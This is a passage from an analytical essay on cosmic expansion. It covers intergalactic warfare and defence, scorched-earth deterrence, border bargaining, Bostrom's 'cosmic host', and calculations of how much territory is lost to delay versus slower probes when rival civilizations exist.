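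The defender's advantage in these calculations is so large that the outcome depends mainly on detection. An attacker could send trillions of cold, dark projectiles, mix them with decoys and have them split into smaller ones near their targets. To find them, the defender could station sensors far outside its galaxy and spread dust along the likely routes. The thin gas in a galaxy's disc would also help, because it would make a large projectile glow red at 90 per cent of light speed. Millidge expects the defender to win this contest but does not claim to have shown it.

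Invaders have the hardest task, because they must slow down. Wiblin says the equipment for slowing down weighs about as much as the equipment for speeding up, but a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed needs about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel to stop each kilogram of cargo from 90 per cent of light speed. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on thin gas, would avoid carrying that fuel. Either method gives off light or heat, possibly for thousands of years, that would be visible to the galaxy's inhabitants, who already have industry in place.

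In Millidge's account, an attacker would therefore send invaders last. Its lasers would first hit everything fixed. Projectiles launched hundreds of thousands of years before the lasers fired would arrive at the same time and attack whatever could move. The attacker would not see the damage until about five million years after firing its lasers. If the defender's sensors failed, the invaders, which would be small self-copying machines, might settle in the wreckage and build their own lasers, which could hit targets from thousands of light years away instead of millions. A defender with hidden reserves and working sensors could stop them while they were few.

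The main conclusion still holds with the corrected numbers. A laser beam spreads more the farther it travels, which handicaps the attacker much more than the defender. A laser one light hour from its target needs a mirror only about four metres wide to produce the same 300-kilometre spot.

### What a conqueror would gain

An attacker that could win a war might still gain too little from it to start one. Sandberg, in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, lists scorched earth among the things that would prevent wars in space. If the defender would destroy its resources rather than give them up, the attacker has little reason to attack.

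Let V be the value of a galaxy's resources, p the chance that an invasion succeeds, d the share of the resources that the defender destroys and K the cost of the war. Invasion pays if

p × (1 − d) × V > K.

If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success and the war costs a fifth of what the galaxy is worth, a defender who destroys more than 60 per cent of the galaxy's value makes the invasion unprofitable. The defender does not need to be able to win, as long as it can do this much damage and the attacker believes that it will.

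Both conditions are hard to meet. Wrecking industry is easy, but most of a galaxy's value to a newcomer may be in its hydrogen, which stars take billions of years to burn. To waste most of it during a war of ten million years, the defender would have to use it up hundreds of times faster than the stars do. The threat may also be hard to believe, because once the invaders are winning, a defender that cares about its surviving people might prefer to surrender the galaxy intact. It could commit itself in advance by leaving the destruction to machines that nobody could call off, but a false alarm would then be catastrophic.

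Sandberg thinks that mutually assured destruction stops working as a deterrent at large enough scales, because neither side could destroy all of the other. A scorched-earth strategy, in which defenders destroy their own resources before an attacker can take them, does not depend on reaching the enemy's home, so distance weakens it less.

### When a prepared defender might lose

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* calls Millidge's result circular because he assumes that the two sides are equally strong. That is too harsh, since equal strength does not by itself imply that the defender wins. But the assumption leaves out how much stronger an attacker would have to be to win. That is the most important number, and nobody has calculated it for a whole war.

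Hanson and colleagues predict territories that differ in size by a factor of up to 300. A large civilization could not bring all of that advantage to one battle, because its distant galaxies would need hundreds of millions of years to send help. The balance depends more on how many galaxies each side holds near the point of attack. This may be why Sandberg also lists flat borders and nearly equal technology among the conditions for peace. Along a flat border, each side holds about half the space around any border galaxy.

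Borders are flat only between civilizations that start at the same time and expand at the same speed. Otherwise they curve around the one that started later. Suppose two civilizations begin a billion light years apart and both expand at three-quarters of light speed, but one starts 400 million years earlier. Ignoring cosmic expansion, they meet 650 million light years from the older civilization's home and 350 million from the younger one's. Near the bulge in the border, the younger civilization has more enemy galaxies than friendly ones around it. A civilization that never left its own galaxy would be far worse off, with enemies on every side.

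An older civilization might have better weapons than a younger one, but this advantage need not last. If technology has a ceiling that civilizations reach within a few million years, a head start of 400 million years brings more territory but no better weapons.

Galaxies that settlers have only just reached are easier to take. Millidge expects wars mainly over galaxies where two groups arrive at about the same time. If settlers expand at three-quarters of light speed and need a million years to fill and fortify a galaxy, only a strip about 750,000 light years wide along the border would be open to dispute. Each side's half of that strip would be about 0.2 per cent of a territory 500 million light years in radius. If they needed 100 million years, about a fifth of the territory would be open to dispute, and the first meeting could lead to a very large war.

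Some attackers might not care about profit. A civilization that believed its neighbour was filling galaxies with suffering might accept any loss to stop it. Scorched earth would not deter such an attacker, and might even achieve its goal. Millidge concedes that a determined enemy could keep up a siege indefinitely, which would force the defender to stay dispersed forever. Wiblin replies that other civilizations would see the war and might intervene, and that an attacker with a specific demand could probably get what it wanted with smaller losses by negotiating. The argument about negotiation is more convincing, since help might take many millions of years to arrive.

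Millidge's comparison leaves out faster-than-light travel and other exceptions to known physics, which could remove the delays that protect the defender. It also leaves out attacks through information, such as malicious code or ideas that spread among the defender's people, which would travel at light speed and take almost no resources to send. He expects cryptography to protect defenders from hacking. He also assumes, on much weaker grounds than his physics, that a mature civilization would be too unified and too careful about copying errors for hostile ideas to take hold.

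*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that war in space favours the attacker. On Earth, a defender usually benefits from nearby supplies, fortified positions and places to hide, while an attacker weakens as it advances. Kleitz thinks that the openness and remoteness of space remove most of these advantages, so a state can defend itself there only by counterattacking immediately. He is writing about states on Earth, whose satellites are far from their bases and follow predictable orbits. The argument does not apply to a civilization that fills a galaxy, because it has supplies all around it and can put its habitats on unpredictable orbits.

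Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, or between factions that share a galaxy, than between galaxies, because a laser aimed with information only a few years old is far more likely to hit. A civilization that could defend its galaxy against outsiders might still be unable to stop its own members from destroying one another.

### A singleton confined to one planet

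Earth follows a predictable orbit and has none of the advantages that protect Millidge's defender. With a large enough mirror, an enemy's laser using the full output of one Sun-like star, rather than a whole galaxy, could deliver enough energy to boil the oceans in about ten seconds and break up the planet in about a week.

Even a world government with complete control over humans could neither see the beam coming nor survive it. A rival could therefore conquer, or at least destroy, a singleton confined to Earth, whereas it would mostly just limit how far a mature and dispersed civilization could expand.

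A civilization would still be vulnerable after building its first Dyson sphere, because the sphere would be another large target on a predictable path. The civilization would have to disperse to be safe, which would make it harder for its parts to act together. Signals take up to about 100,000 years to cross the disc of the Milky Way, so billions of habitats spread through it could not wait for instructions. A government that kept its decision-makers together for speed would give an enemy an ideal target. The civilizations hardest to destroy would therefore be those that relied less on a capital than on rules or values already held in every habitat.

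### Bargaining at the border

Even if neither civilization can conquer the other, they could fight for millions of years over the galaxies between them, and an agreement could save both the resources they would use up in the war. Suppose 100 galaxies are in dispute, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning them all, and a war would use up resources worth 20 galaxies on each side. Fighting is then worth 40 galaxies on average to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker one, so any deal that gives the stronger side between 40 and 80 is better for both. Strong defences widen this range because they increase the resources that a war uses up.

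The deal can still fail if both sides are too confident. If one thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other thinks its own chance is 80 per cent, the first will demand at least 70 of the 100 galaxies and the second at least 60. Two superintelligent governments might judge their chances very accurately if they had the same evidence, but they would have good reasons to hide some of it. Millidge advises defenders to keep reserve industry cold and out of sight. This protects it from a first strike, but an enemy that cannot see it will underestimate how much it would lose by fighting.

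They would also have trouble checking whether the other side was keeping an agreement. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that agreements might have to be limited to what each side can verify at the border. It is easy to check that a civilization is staying out of a particular galaxy, but harder to check that it isn't building intergalactic lasers, partly because, as Millidge notes, a peaceful civilization might use the same equipment to transmit power. Light from a secret project 500 million light years behind the border would also be 500 million years old when it reached the border.

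It is unclear who would negotiate on a singleton's behalf. In an interview with Wiblin, Sandberg points out that one side of an intergalactic civilization might have to wait a billion years to learn what deals the other side had made with aliens. A signal would take that long to cross a territory 500 million light years in radius. By then, settlers on opposite sides could have made contradictory promises. A singleton could instead decide on a bargaining policy before anyone leaves, and make it simple enough for settlers to apply without consulting anyone. A rule that each civilization keeps the galaxies it reaches first would need almost no negotiation, and strong defences would largely enforce it.

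Trade might give both sides a further reason to keep the peace. Sandberg doubts that they would exchange raw materials, since shipping would cost more than the goods were worth, but they could exchange information or services. Information travels at the speed of light and can cross borders that neither side would let a ship cross. However, whichever side sent something valuable first might wait millions of years to learn whether the other had kept the bargain.

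### Singletons formed by shared values

Two civilizations might in principle agree so closely that they formed a singleton without conquest, in one of the looser senses Bostrom allows. Such a singleton would form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as a single agency. Meeting aliens who held these values would be much like meeting settlers from Earth.

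A shared goal makes two civilizations one agency only if neither cares which of them achieves it. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that a superintelligent machine that wanted a high reward for itself would not benefit from another machine that wanted the same for itself. Similarly, two civilizations that each wanted the most territory for their own descendants would have reason to quarrel even though their values matched.

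The other kind rests on a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Let B be the benefit of their favour, m the chance that they can tell who is following the code, and C the cost of following it. A newcomer gains by joining if

m × B > C.

As more civilizations joined, B would grow, until even selfish ones found joining worthwhile. But m depends on what the code demands, because neighbours could easily see whether someone had crossed a border but could hardly tell how a civilization hundreds of millions of light years away treated its own members.

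A code that only required civilizations to respect each other's borders would therefore be fairly easy to enforce, but it would not create a singleton. For that, Bostrom requires a code demanding enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society. Such a code might govern how each civilization used its energy, what minds it created and which projects it supported, and outsiders could check very little of that. Expanding civilizations could probably sustain only a code that left each of them supreme within its own borders.

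### The cosmic host

In a 2024 paper, Bostrom suggests that civilizations might follow common norms even if they never met. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent machines, gods, or beings who run our world as a computer simulation. He thinks such a host probably exists, mostly because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may live in a simulation. He considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains other civilizations, so a singleton from Earth might never meet most members of the host.

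Civilizations could influence places they cannot reach. Suppose a distant civilization controls a region whose inhabitants matter to Earth's descendants. It might treat those inhabitants better if it predicts that Earth's descendants will respect its wishes in their own region. If Earth's descendants can work this out, they have a reason to respect those wishes, even if the two civilizations never communicate. Common norms might also develop where civilizations do meet, or because advanced civilizations tend to develop similar values.

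If there are such norms, Bostrom argues, self-interest and morality both give us reasons to follow them. In one of his comparisons, a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train may have a moral reason to leave the window open if the others want it open, even if the traveller is strong enough to close it. He wants humanity to make any superintelligence it builds a "good cosmic citizen", which would cooperate widely, use only its permitted share of resources for its own purposes, and perhaps help to settle other members' conflicts. It would also not insist on its own idea of a fair division. Votes might go to each civilization, each person or each unit of energy, and a newcomer should not assume that the system it prefers is the right one.

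Being bound by an agreement with other civilizations is in tension with a singleton's supremacy. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes a norm, which is a standard that several parties expect one another to keep, from domination, in which one party can impose a rule on the rest with almost no effort. A singleton that kept a border agreement among equals could still be supreme at home, but one that obeyed because a much stronger civilization could destroy it would not be, even if both behaved the same way.

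The post also lists five assumptions behind the idea of a cosmic host. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognizable way, some of them must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Those preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

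The assumption that alien civilizations are rational is open to doubt. The post cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not generally lead to human thought and technology. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent but don't build radio telescopes, and alien minds might differ from ours far more than the minds of these animals do. This objection is strongest against the proposal's idea of prediction without contact, which works only if each side can model how the other makes decisions. Two civilizations that meet at a border can at least observe each other's behavior.

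The post suggests some norms that many cooperative civilizations might adopt, including accurate beliefs, concern for every being that can be harmed, a priority on preventing extreme suffering, and caution about irreversible changes. Some human philosophers favour all of these, so the list may reflect human philosophy more than what aliens would accept.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering cosmic norms, and perhaps more willing to follow them. Present AI systems do not lean that way on their own. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up to the LessWrong post, gave several models from early 2026 scenarios with three possible answers and asked which answer they cared about least. Nearly all chose the one that favoured the cosmic host, with Google's Gemini as the exception. This is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would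 conclude, but it suggests that deference to distant civilizations would not appear automatically.

Bostrom's advice to give a superintelligence easily satisfied goals would be useful even if there were no cosmic host. He observes that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A civilization with such goals has little reason to gamble on a war, even when the odds are in its favour, and can accept a border that a civilization wanting more would fight over. Bostrom suggests that it might be technically easier to give a superintelligence such goals than to align it fully with what humans want.

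## Whether rivals make faster expansion worthwhile

Expanding faster can mean launching the first probes sooner, sending faster probes, or taking nearby resources sooner in order to build more. These aims compete, because a civilization that launches at once has less time to improve its probes. If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, rivals are a much better reason to send faster probes than to launch sooner. If the nearest rivals are about a billion light years away, Earth's descendants would lose a few millionths of the territory by delaying launch a thousand years, but can lose more than half of it by using slow probes.

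### What a delay costs

Suppose rivals surround Earth, their frontiers are now at a distance D on every side, and everyone expands at the same speed v. Ignore cosmic expansion for the moment. If Earth's descendants leave today, they meet the rivals halfway. If they leave after a delay τ, the rivals cover a distance vτ in the meantime, and the two sides divide what is left. The border is then at

R = (D − vτ) / 2,

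which is vτ/2 closer to Earth. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a short delay costs about three times the fractional loss of radius:

share of volume lost ≈ 3 × (vτ/2) / (D/2) = 3vτ / D.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the distances to expanding civilizations in Olson's model at around a billion light years, which is within the range that Hanson and colleagues estimate. At that distance, if every civilization expands at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay loses about one part in 330 million of the territory. Ord used the same formula in his 2023 comment on aliens and rounded the result to one part in 300 million. He calculated that a year's delay would lose a millionth of the territory only if the rivals were within about 3 million light years. At that range, the positions of individual galaxies would matter a great deal.

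In an empty universe, the only loss comes from cosmic expansion. Ord puts this loss at one part in 5 billion a year, and the share is about the same for any speed above 2 per cent of light speed. The table compares this loss with the loss to rivals when everyone travels at nearly the speed of light.

| Delay | No rivals | Rivals 3 billion light years away | Rivals 1 billion light years away | Rivals 500 million light years away |
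|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 10% | 27% | 49% |

If rivals are a billion light years away, each year of delay loses a civilization about sixteen times as large a share of its territory as it would without rivals, but far fewer galaxies. Its whole territory would hold only about 470,000 galaxies, at the density Ord uses, and it would lose about one for every 700 years it waited, instead of three a year.

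For a planner who doesn't know whether rivals exist and wants to settle as many galaxies as possible, nearly all the galaxies at stake are in the case where there are no rivals. With an even chance of rivals, the expected loss from each year of delay is still about one part in 5 billion. The possibility of rivals makes delay noticeably worse only for a planner who cares about the share of the available territory. Whether losing some of that share matters morally is a separate question.

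The formula leaves out civilizations that might start during the delay, in space that Earth's descendants would otherwise have settled by then. The chance of this is roughly the delay divided by the time until the first meeting, or about two in a million for a thousand-year delay. Counting these civilizations could make the loss somewhat larger but would not change its scale.

### Why speed matters more than the starting date

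Now let Earth's descendants travel at v₁ and the rivals at v₂. If both sides set out at once, they close the gap in a time D/(v₁ + v₂), so on the line between the two origins the border lies at

R = D × v₁ / (v₁ + v₂).

A delay τ changes this to v₁ × (D − v₂τ) / (v₁ + v₂). The delay subtracts a fixed distance from a very large one, whereas a lower speed reduces the whole distance in proportion.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe three probes that show how large the difference can be. All three carry a 30-gram payload but brake in different ways. A 35-tonne probe with a fission rocket can stop from 50 per cent of light speed, a 15-tonne probe with a fusion rocket from 80 per cent, and a 5-kilogram probe that burns antimatter from 99 per cent. The table assumes that the rivals are a billion light years away and already have the fastest kind.

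| Speed of Earth's probes | Distance to the border | Territory, compared with matching the rivals' speed | Longest wait worth accepting to get 99% probes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 336 million light years | 30% | 332 million years |
| 80% | 447 million light years | 71% | 107 million years |
| 99% | 500 million light years | 100% | none |

The antimatter probe is so light that launching it takes less than a hundredth of the energy needed for the fission probe, not counting the energy needed to make the antimatter. A civilization that waited for this technology might therefore launch more probes as well as faster ones.

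Rivals make speed less valuable than it would be in an empty universe. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed multiplies the territory by almost eight if nobody else is there, but only by about three in the table, because the rivals' speed limits what Earth's descendants can gain. Rivals also shorten the delay that a small increase in speed would justify, though it is still far longer than any delay people are likely to debate. A 0.1 per cent increase is worth a delay of about 16 million years in an empty universe, and about 500,000 years with equally fast rivals a billion light years away.

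Olson expects mature civilizations to all reach nearly the same speed limit. If he is right, Earth's descendants can't expand much faster than their rivals. The realistic danger is that they launch before reaching that limit and expand more slowly than their rivals.

### When waiting for better probes pays

*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes a limited rule it calls the incessant obsolescence postulate: whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive before it with more modern equipment. If technology kept improving this way, there might never be a good time to launch. But no probe can pass the speed of light, so the gains in speed must shrink, and eventually waiting longer no longer brings an earlier arrival.

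Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculates when this happens for nearby stars, building on work that Kennedy published in 2006. Suppose a trip would take T years with today's probes and speeds double every h years. A probe that leaves after t years will arrive

t + T / 2^(t/h)

years from now. Heller finds that top speeds doubled about every 15 years between a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, if a trip takes 100 years today, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive 55 years from now. Once the trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer helps.

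Over intergalactic distances, much smaller improvements are worth waiting for. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a probe that leaves now at speed v₁ with one that leaves after a delay d at a higher speed v₂. The later probe arrives first at a target at distance L if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting about a year to gain an extra billionth of light speed. The rule also gives the distance at which a later probe overtakes an earlier one. If the first leaves at 50 per cent of light speed and the second leaves a thousand years later at 99 per cent, the second overtakes the first after about 1,000 light years, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way's disc.

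The wait need not be long by cosmic standards. Suppose the energy engineers can give a probe keeps growing at Heller's historical rate after probes reach a fifth of light speed. Under Sandberg's rule, the time to launch towards targets a billion light years away would then come only about 140 years later. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and it could not continue for that long, because the probes would end up within a few billionths of light speed. Sandberg estimates that at 99.7 per cent of light speed, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a metre-wide cube to the melting point of iron. Once engineers reach a limit like this, waiting longer would not make the probes faster.

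A civilization doesn't have to follow the rule literally, which could keep it at home for millions of years if its engineers kept finding tiny improvements. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launches take few resources, so it can send its present probes now and better ones later. The later probes will reach distant targets before the earlier ones, provided that the earlier settlers don't stop them on the way.

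### Gathering resources near home

More resources can also buy speed. In Sandberg's model, a civilization turns a fraction f of its available matter into probes and converts the rest into the energy that launches them. With perfect conversion, the probes travel at

v = c × √(1 − f²).

Probes travel at 80 per cent of light speed if 60 per cent of the matter is made into probes, and at 96 per cent if only 27 per cent is. A civilization that first collects more matter can launch the same number of probes at a higher speed.

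Sandberg illustrates this with two groups from the same solar system racing to a target 200 light years away. One group has 80 per cent of the system's resources and launches immediately at 83 per cent of light speed, so it arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 55 per cent of light speed, so the trip would take it 361 years. But if it first spreads through the surrounding space and pools the matter it finds there before launching, it can arrive after 214 years. It must gather for at least 7 years to win, but more than 40 years is too long, because even light needs 200 years to reach the target.

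The example is fragile because it assumes that the slower group can use new resources at once. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate of about 40 years to put them to use, which would wipe out the 26-year lead. He also points out that the stronger group made a serious mistake by not gathering resources first too. The strategy is more convincing over longer distances. If the target were 2 million light years away, the stronger group's probes would arrive about 400,000 years after light, giving the slower group plenty of time to build industry around nearby stars and still overtake them.

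The same approach looks even better against alien rivals. If the rivals are a billion light years away, spending 10,000 years on nearby stars reduces the final territory by about three parts in 100,000. If that delay lets Earth's descendants travel at 99 per cent of light speed instead of 83, and the rivals also travel at 99, the final territory is about a third larger.

The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so Sandberg considers having probes stop along the way to gather fuel and relaunch. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years, while one that stops every billion years can reach about 7.5 billion. The extra range matters mainly if there are no rival civilizations. If the border with a rival is only 500 million light years away, fast probes lose just a few per cent of their speed before reaching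 it.

Gathering this energy uses up little of what the settlers reach. The radius of the region they must harvest grows with the cube root of the energy they need, so giving each probe 100 million times as much energy requires a region only 464 times as wide. One solar system's mass would be enough to send about 54 million kilograms of probes at 96 per cent of light speed to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. Sandberg's figure is a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error.

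Sandberg therefore concludes that even very fast settlement need not waste much. This conflicts with Hanson's picture of colonists burning the cosmic commons. The race Hanson describes requires many generations of short hops, but probes that cross between galaxies in one flight go through far fewer generations.

Competing groups could still waste a great deal even if they had all reached the speed limit. Each might launch enormous numbers of probes, hoping that one would get through first. Settlers could waste far more after they arrived. Sandberg cites an argument that the same energy might support up to 10^30 times as much computation if a civilization waited until the universe was much colder. If so, a conflict that used up resources early could destroy nearly all their potential value, although Ord notes that other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting. Sandberg thinks settlers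 therefore need good ground rules before they lose contact with one another.

### How far to aim

Sandberg also considers where a civilization should send its probes if others are expanding and everyone keeps what they reach first. If it knows how common the others are, it should concentrate on the distance at which frontiers typically meet, because closer regions contain little space and others will probably have claimed more distant ones before the probes arrive.

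If the density of rivals is unknown and every order of magnitude seems equally likely, Sandberg recommends prioritizing each distance r in proportion to 1/r. This gives equal weight to every tenfold range, so targets between 10 million and 100 million light years away get as much effort as those between 100 million and a billion. Earth's descendants would probably face this uncertainty, because reasonable estimates of the probability of rivals differ widely. If rivals are so rare that a civilization would meet none within reach, it can ignore them and aim for the edge of the reachable universe.

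The formula for the best distance contains an error. Sandberg defines λ as the rate at which civilizations appear per volume of spacetime, which means per cubic light year per year. He then gives the typical distance as λ^(−1/3), which is a distance only if λ is the number of civilizations per volume of space. For a steady rate in static space, Olson's formula for the unclaimed share becomes exp(−πλv³t⁴/3). Half of space is therefore taken after a time

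t = (0.66 / (λv³))^(1/4),

by which time the oldest frontiers have travelled about 0.9 × (v/λ)^(1/4). If civilizations appeared 10,000 times less often, the best distance would be 10 times as great, whereas Sandberg's formula makes it 22 times. The 1/r rule survives the correction, because treating every order of magnitude equally gives the same result whichever power is right.

Sandberg's condition for ignoring rivals, λ < (4π/3)/d³, where d is the greatest distance a probe can reach, needs more repair. Let n be the number of expanding civilizations per volume of space, all starting now at nearly light speed. The expected number within a distance x is (4π/3) × n × x³. As Ord's limits imply, territories can overlap if their homes are up to 2d apart, so Earth should expect less than one such rival only if

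n < 3 / (4π × (2d)³) = 3 / (32πd³).

This limit is about 140 times lower than Sandberg's. At the density he treats as safe, Earth would have about 140 rivals close enough to take some of what its descendants could reach. Even at the corrected limit, Earth would have only a 37 per cent chance of having no such rivals.

If cosmic expansion stopped accelerating, the reachable universe would have no edge, so rivals would matter at any density above zero. A singleton that waited would then lose territory only to rivals.

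### When a rival is already visible

Olson, in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, asks what would be left for a young civilization that could see an older one expanding. He finds that almost any plausible sighting means the young civilization will have less territory in the future, even if the rival is extremely far away. He also finds that a higher practical speed limit helps the newcomer only up to a point.

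A rival's frontier is closer than it looks because its light takes time to reach Earth. Suppose a rival at distance D has just become visible, and both sides expand at the same speed v, written as a fraction of light speed. If the rival began expanding when that light left its home, its frontier has already covered a share v of the distance to Earth. If Earth's descendants leave immediately, the border will lie D(1 − v)/2 from Earth on the line between the two homes. At half of light speed, that is a quarter of the way to the rival's home, but at nine-tenths it is only a twentieth.

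The border also curves around Earth. In a direction at an angle θ from the rival, it lies at

r = D(1 − v²) / (2(v + cos θ)),

and where cos θ is below −v there is no border at all. The open directions form a cone pointing away from the rival. The cone covers (1 − v)/2 of the sky, which is 25 per cent at half of light speed and 5 per cent at nine-tenths. If we measure distances on today's scale, cosmic expansion leaves this shape unchanged and adds an outer limit at v × 16.5 billion light years. The table gives the share of the reachable universe that Earth's descendants would settle.

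| Speed of both sides | No rival | Rival seen 10 billion light years away | Rival seen 1 billion light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 75% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| 90% | 73% | 7% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The newcomer does best if the speed limit is about three-quarters of light speed. Above that, it loses more territory to the rival's head start than it gains from the extra speed. At very high speeds, the newcomer's share less than doubles if the rival is ten times farther away, because a more distant rival must have started earlier to be visible now.

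If the rival's speed is fixed, Earth's descendants always gain territory by travelling faster. A higher speed limit hurts them only because the rival has been travelling at the same high speed for longer, so these results don't mean that Earth's descendants should travel slowly.

Two visible rivals could close off every direction. Ignoring the outer limit, this happens if they are more than 2 × arccos(v) apart in the sky, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. At three-quarters of light speed, that angle is about 83 degrees. If the rivals lie in random directions, the chance that they close off every direction is v², which is 25 per cent at half of light speed and 81 per cent at nine-tenths. The real chance is probably higher, since these calculations assume that astronomers detect each expansion at its very beginning and that no other rivals are on their way.

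A visible rival would also increase the loss from delay. If astronomers had just seen one start expanding from a billion light years away at 90 per cent of light speed, its frontier would now be only 100 million light years from Earth. Each year of delay would then lose about one part in 37 million of the territory in that direction. A century of delay would still lose less than three parts in a million.

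### Closer rivals, races on Earth and mistakes made in haste

A much closer rival would change these numbers. If a frontier moving at nearly light speed were 50,000 light years away, inside the Milky Way, a century's delay would lose about 0.6 per cent of the territory. But such a rival must have started within roughly the last 100,000 years, about a hundred-thousandth of the last 10 billion years, because an older one in our galaxy would already have arrived. A slow rival could have been nearby for much longer, but it would take little territory during the delay. Launching sooner would not help against Vinding's quiet expanders, which would already be here.

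Earth would have time to prepare even if it met a rival unusually early. In the 1-in-100 case from the faster scenario of Hanson and colleagues, both sides move at three-quarters of light speed and meet in 6 million years, so the rival's frontier would now be about 9 million light years away. Earth would lose one part in 4 million of its territory by delaying a year, and one part in 40,000 by delaying a century.

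Small delays can matter much more to groups competing on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a first mover could begin settling space before anyone could intercept it, because no pursuer can exceed the speed of light. If every group's probes travelled at the same maximum speed, even a one-year lead would last forever.

Below that limit, the first to leave may not win. Sandberg argues that if two mature groups can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources wins by sending faster probes to the same targets. A probe that leaves a year early at 80 per cent of light speed is overtaken after about 65 light years by one travelling at 81 per cent. The weaker group's best hope is to launch early and in secret. This incentive to rush may be a reason for common control, but it would exist without any aliens. A group that gave alien rivals a billion light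 years away as its reason for launching a century early would save only about three ten-millionths of the territory for life from Earth.

That small gain must also be weighed against the chance of an irreversible mistake. A delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that expansion goes well by a larger proportion than the share of territory lost. With rivals a billion light years away, a century of preparation is worthwhile if it improves that chance by more than one part in 3.3 million. A 1 per cent improvement would justify waiting about 3.3 million years, compared with about 50 million in an empty universe.

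Mistakes would be hardest to correct if the first settlers left at the highest possible speed, because nobody could overtake them. If they left at 90 per cent of light speed, a second group could leave a thousand years later at 99 per cent and pass them after about 10,000 light years. The second group still would not recover galaxies that the first had already fortified. This is a reason to settle questions about the settlers' values and instructions before any long-range launch.

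The strongest reason to hurry is that a civilization might destroy itself while it waits. If a civilization confined to one planet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction each year, its chance of destruction over a thousand years is nearly 10 per cent. That is about 30,000 times the share of territory it would lose by waiting that long if its rivals were a billion light years away. Settlements around the Sun and nearby stars could reduce this danger within decades or centuries, and would provide resources for faster probes. Launches to distant galaxies can wait, because they would not reduce the danger for millions of years.

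## What is lost if another civilization takes the space

If another civilization settles a galaxy that Earth's descendants fail to reach, the size of the loss depends on what that civilization does with it. Calculations of the harm from delay count every such galaxy as a loss regardless. Racing others for resources makes sense only if Earth's descendants would use those resources better. Some estimates suggest that other civilizations would eventually use most of the space anyway, but it is much harder to judge whether they would use it well.

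### The net value of claiming space

Let R be the resources that Earth's descendants could take, u_h the value they would produce from each unit, and u_a the value that other civilizations would produce from it. The claimed-anyway share, s, is the fraction of R that others would use if Earth's descendants did not. If Earth's descendants expand, they produce R × u_h. If they don't, others produce s × R × u_a, and the rest of the space stays empty and adds nothing. The net value of expanding is therefore

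R × (u_h − s × u_a).

The table gives this value per unit of resources, with u_h set to 1.

| Claimed-anyway share | Others produce as much value | Others produce half as much | Others produce nothing of value | Others do as much harm as Earth's descendants would do good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 84% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

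If other civilizations would otherwise take 84 per cent of the space that Earth's descendants settle, and would use it equally well, Earth's descendants add only 16 per cent of the value they appear to create. If the other civilizations would create over 19 per cent more value from the same space, expansion from Earth makes the universe worse, even if everything that Earth's descendants build is good.

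Which share to use depends on the decision. For the question of what would happen if Earth's descendants never expanded, the right share is the average over everything they could have taken. A race affects only the galaxies near a future border, which a rival will settle if Earth's descendants arrive late, so the last row applies. If both sides produce equal value, the rival gains exactly what Earth's descendants lose, so neither hurrying to beat the rival nor sending faster probes to push the border outward increases the total value. Galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of Earth's reach are different, because some of them will stay empty if Earth's descendants don't settle them.

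### Where the figure of 84 per cent comes from

Riché (2025) proposes two hypotheses in a series of posts, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. The first, the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, is that people making decisions should assume that other civilizations will eventually claim most of the resources humanity could have taken. The second, the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, is that those civilizations would produce about as much value per unit of resources, in expectation, as humanity's descendants would. If both are true, whether humanity ever expands matters much less than how good its civilization would be if it did.

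The 84 per cent figure comes from the fifth post, *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources*. Riché derived it from a graph in Cook's 2022 reconstruction of the grabby aliens model, without running a new simulation. The graph shows, across many possible universes, how much of the space Earth's descendants would take would stay empty if they did not take it. Riché estimated the average by eye at 18 per cent, then measured areas on the graph in pixels and got 16 per cent, which leaves 84 per cent for other civilizations.

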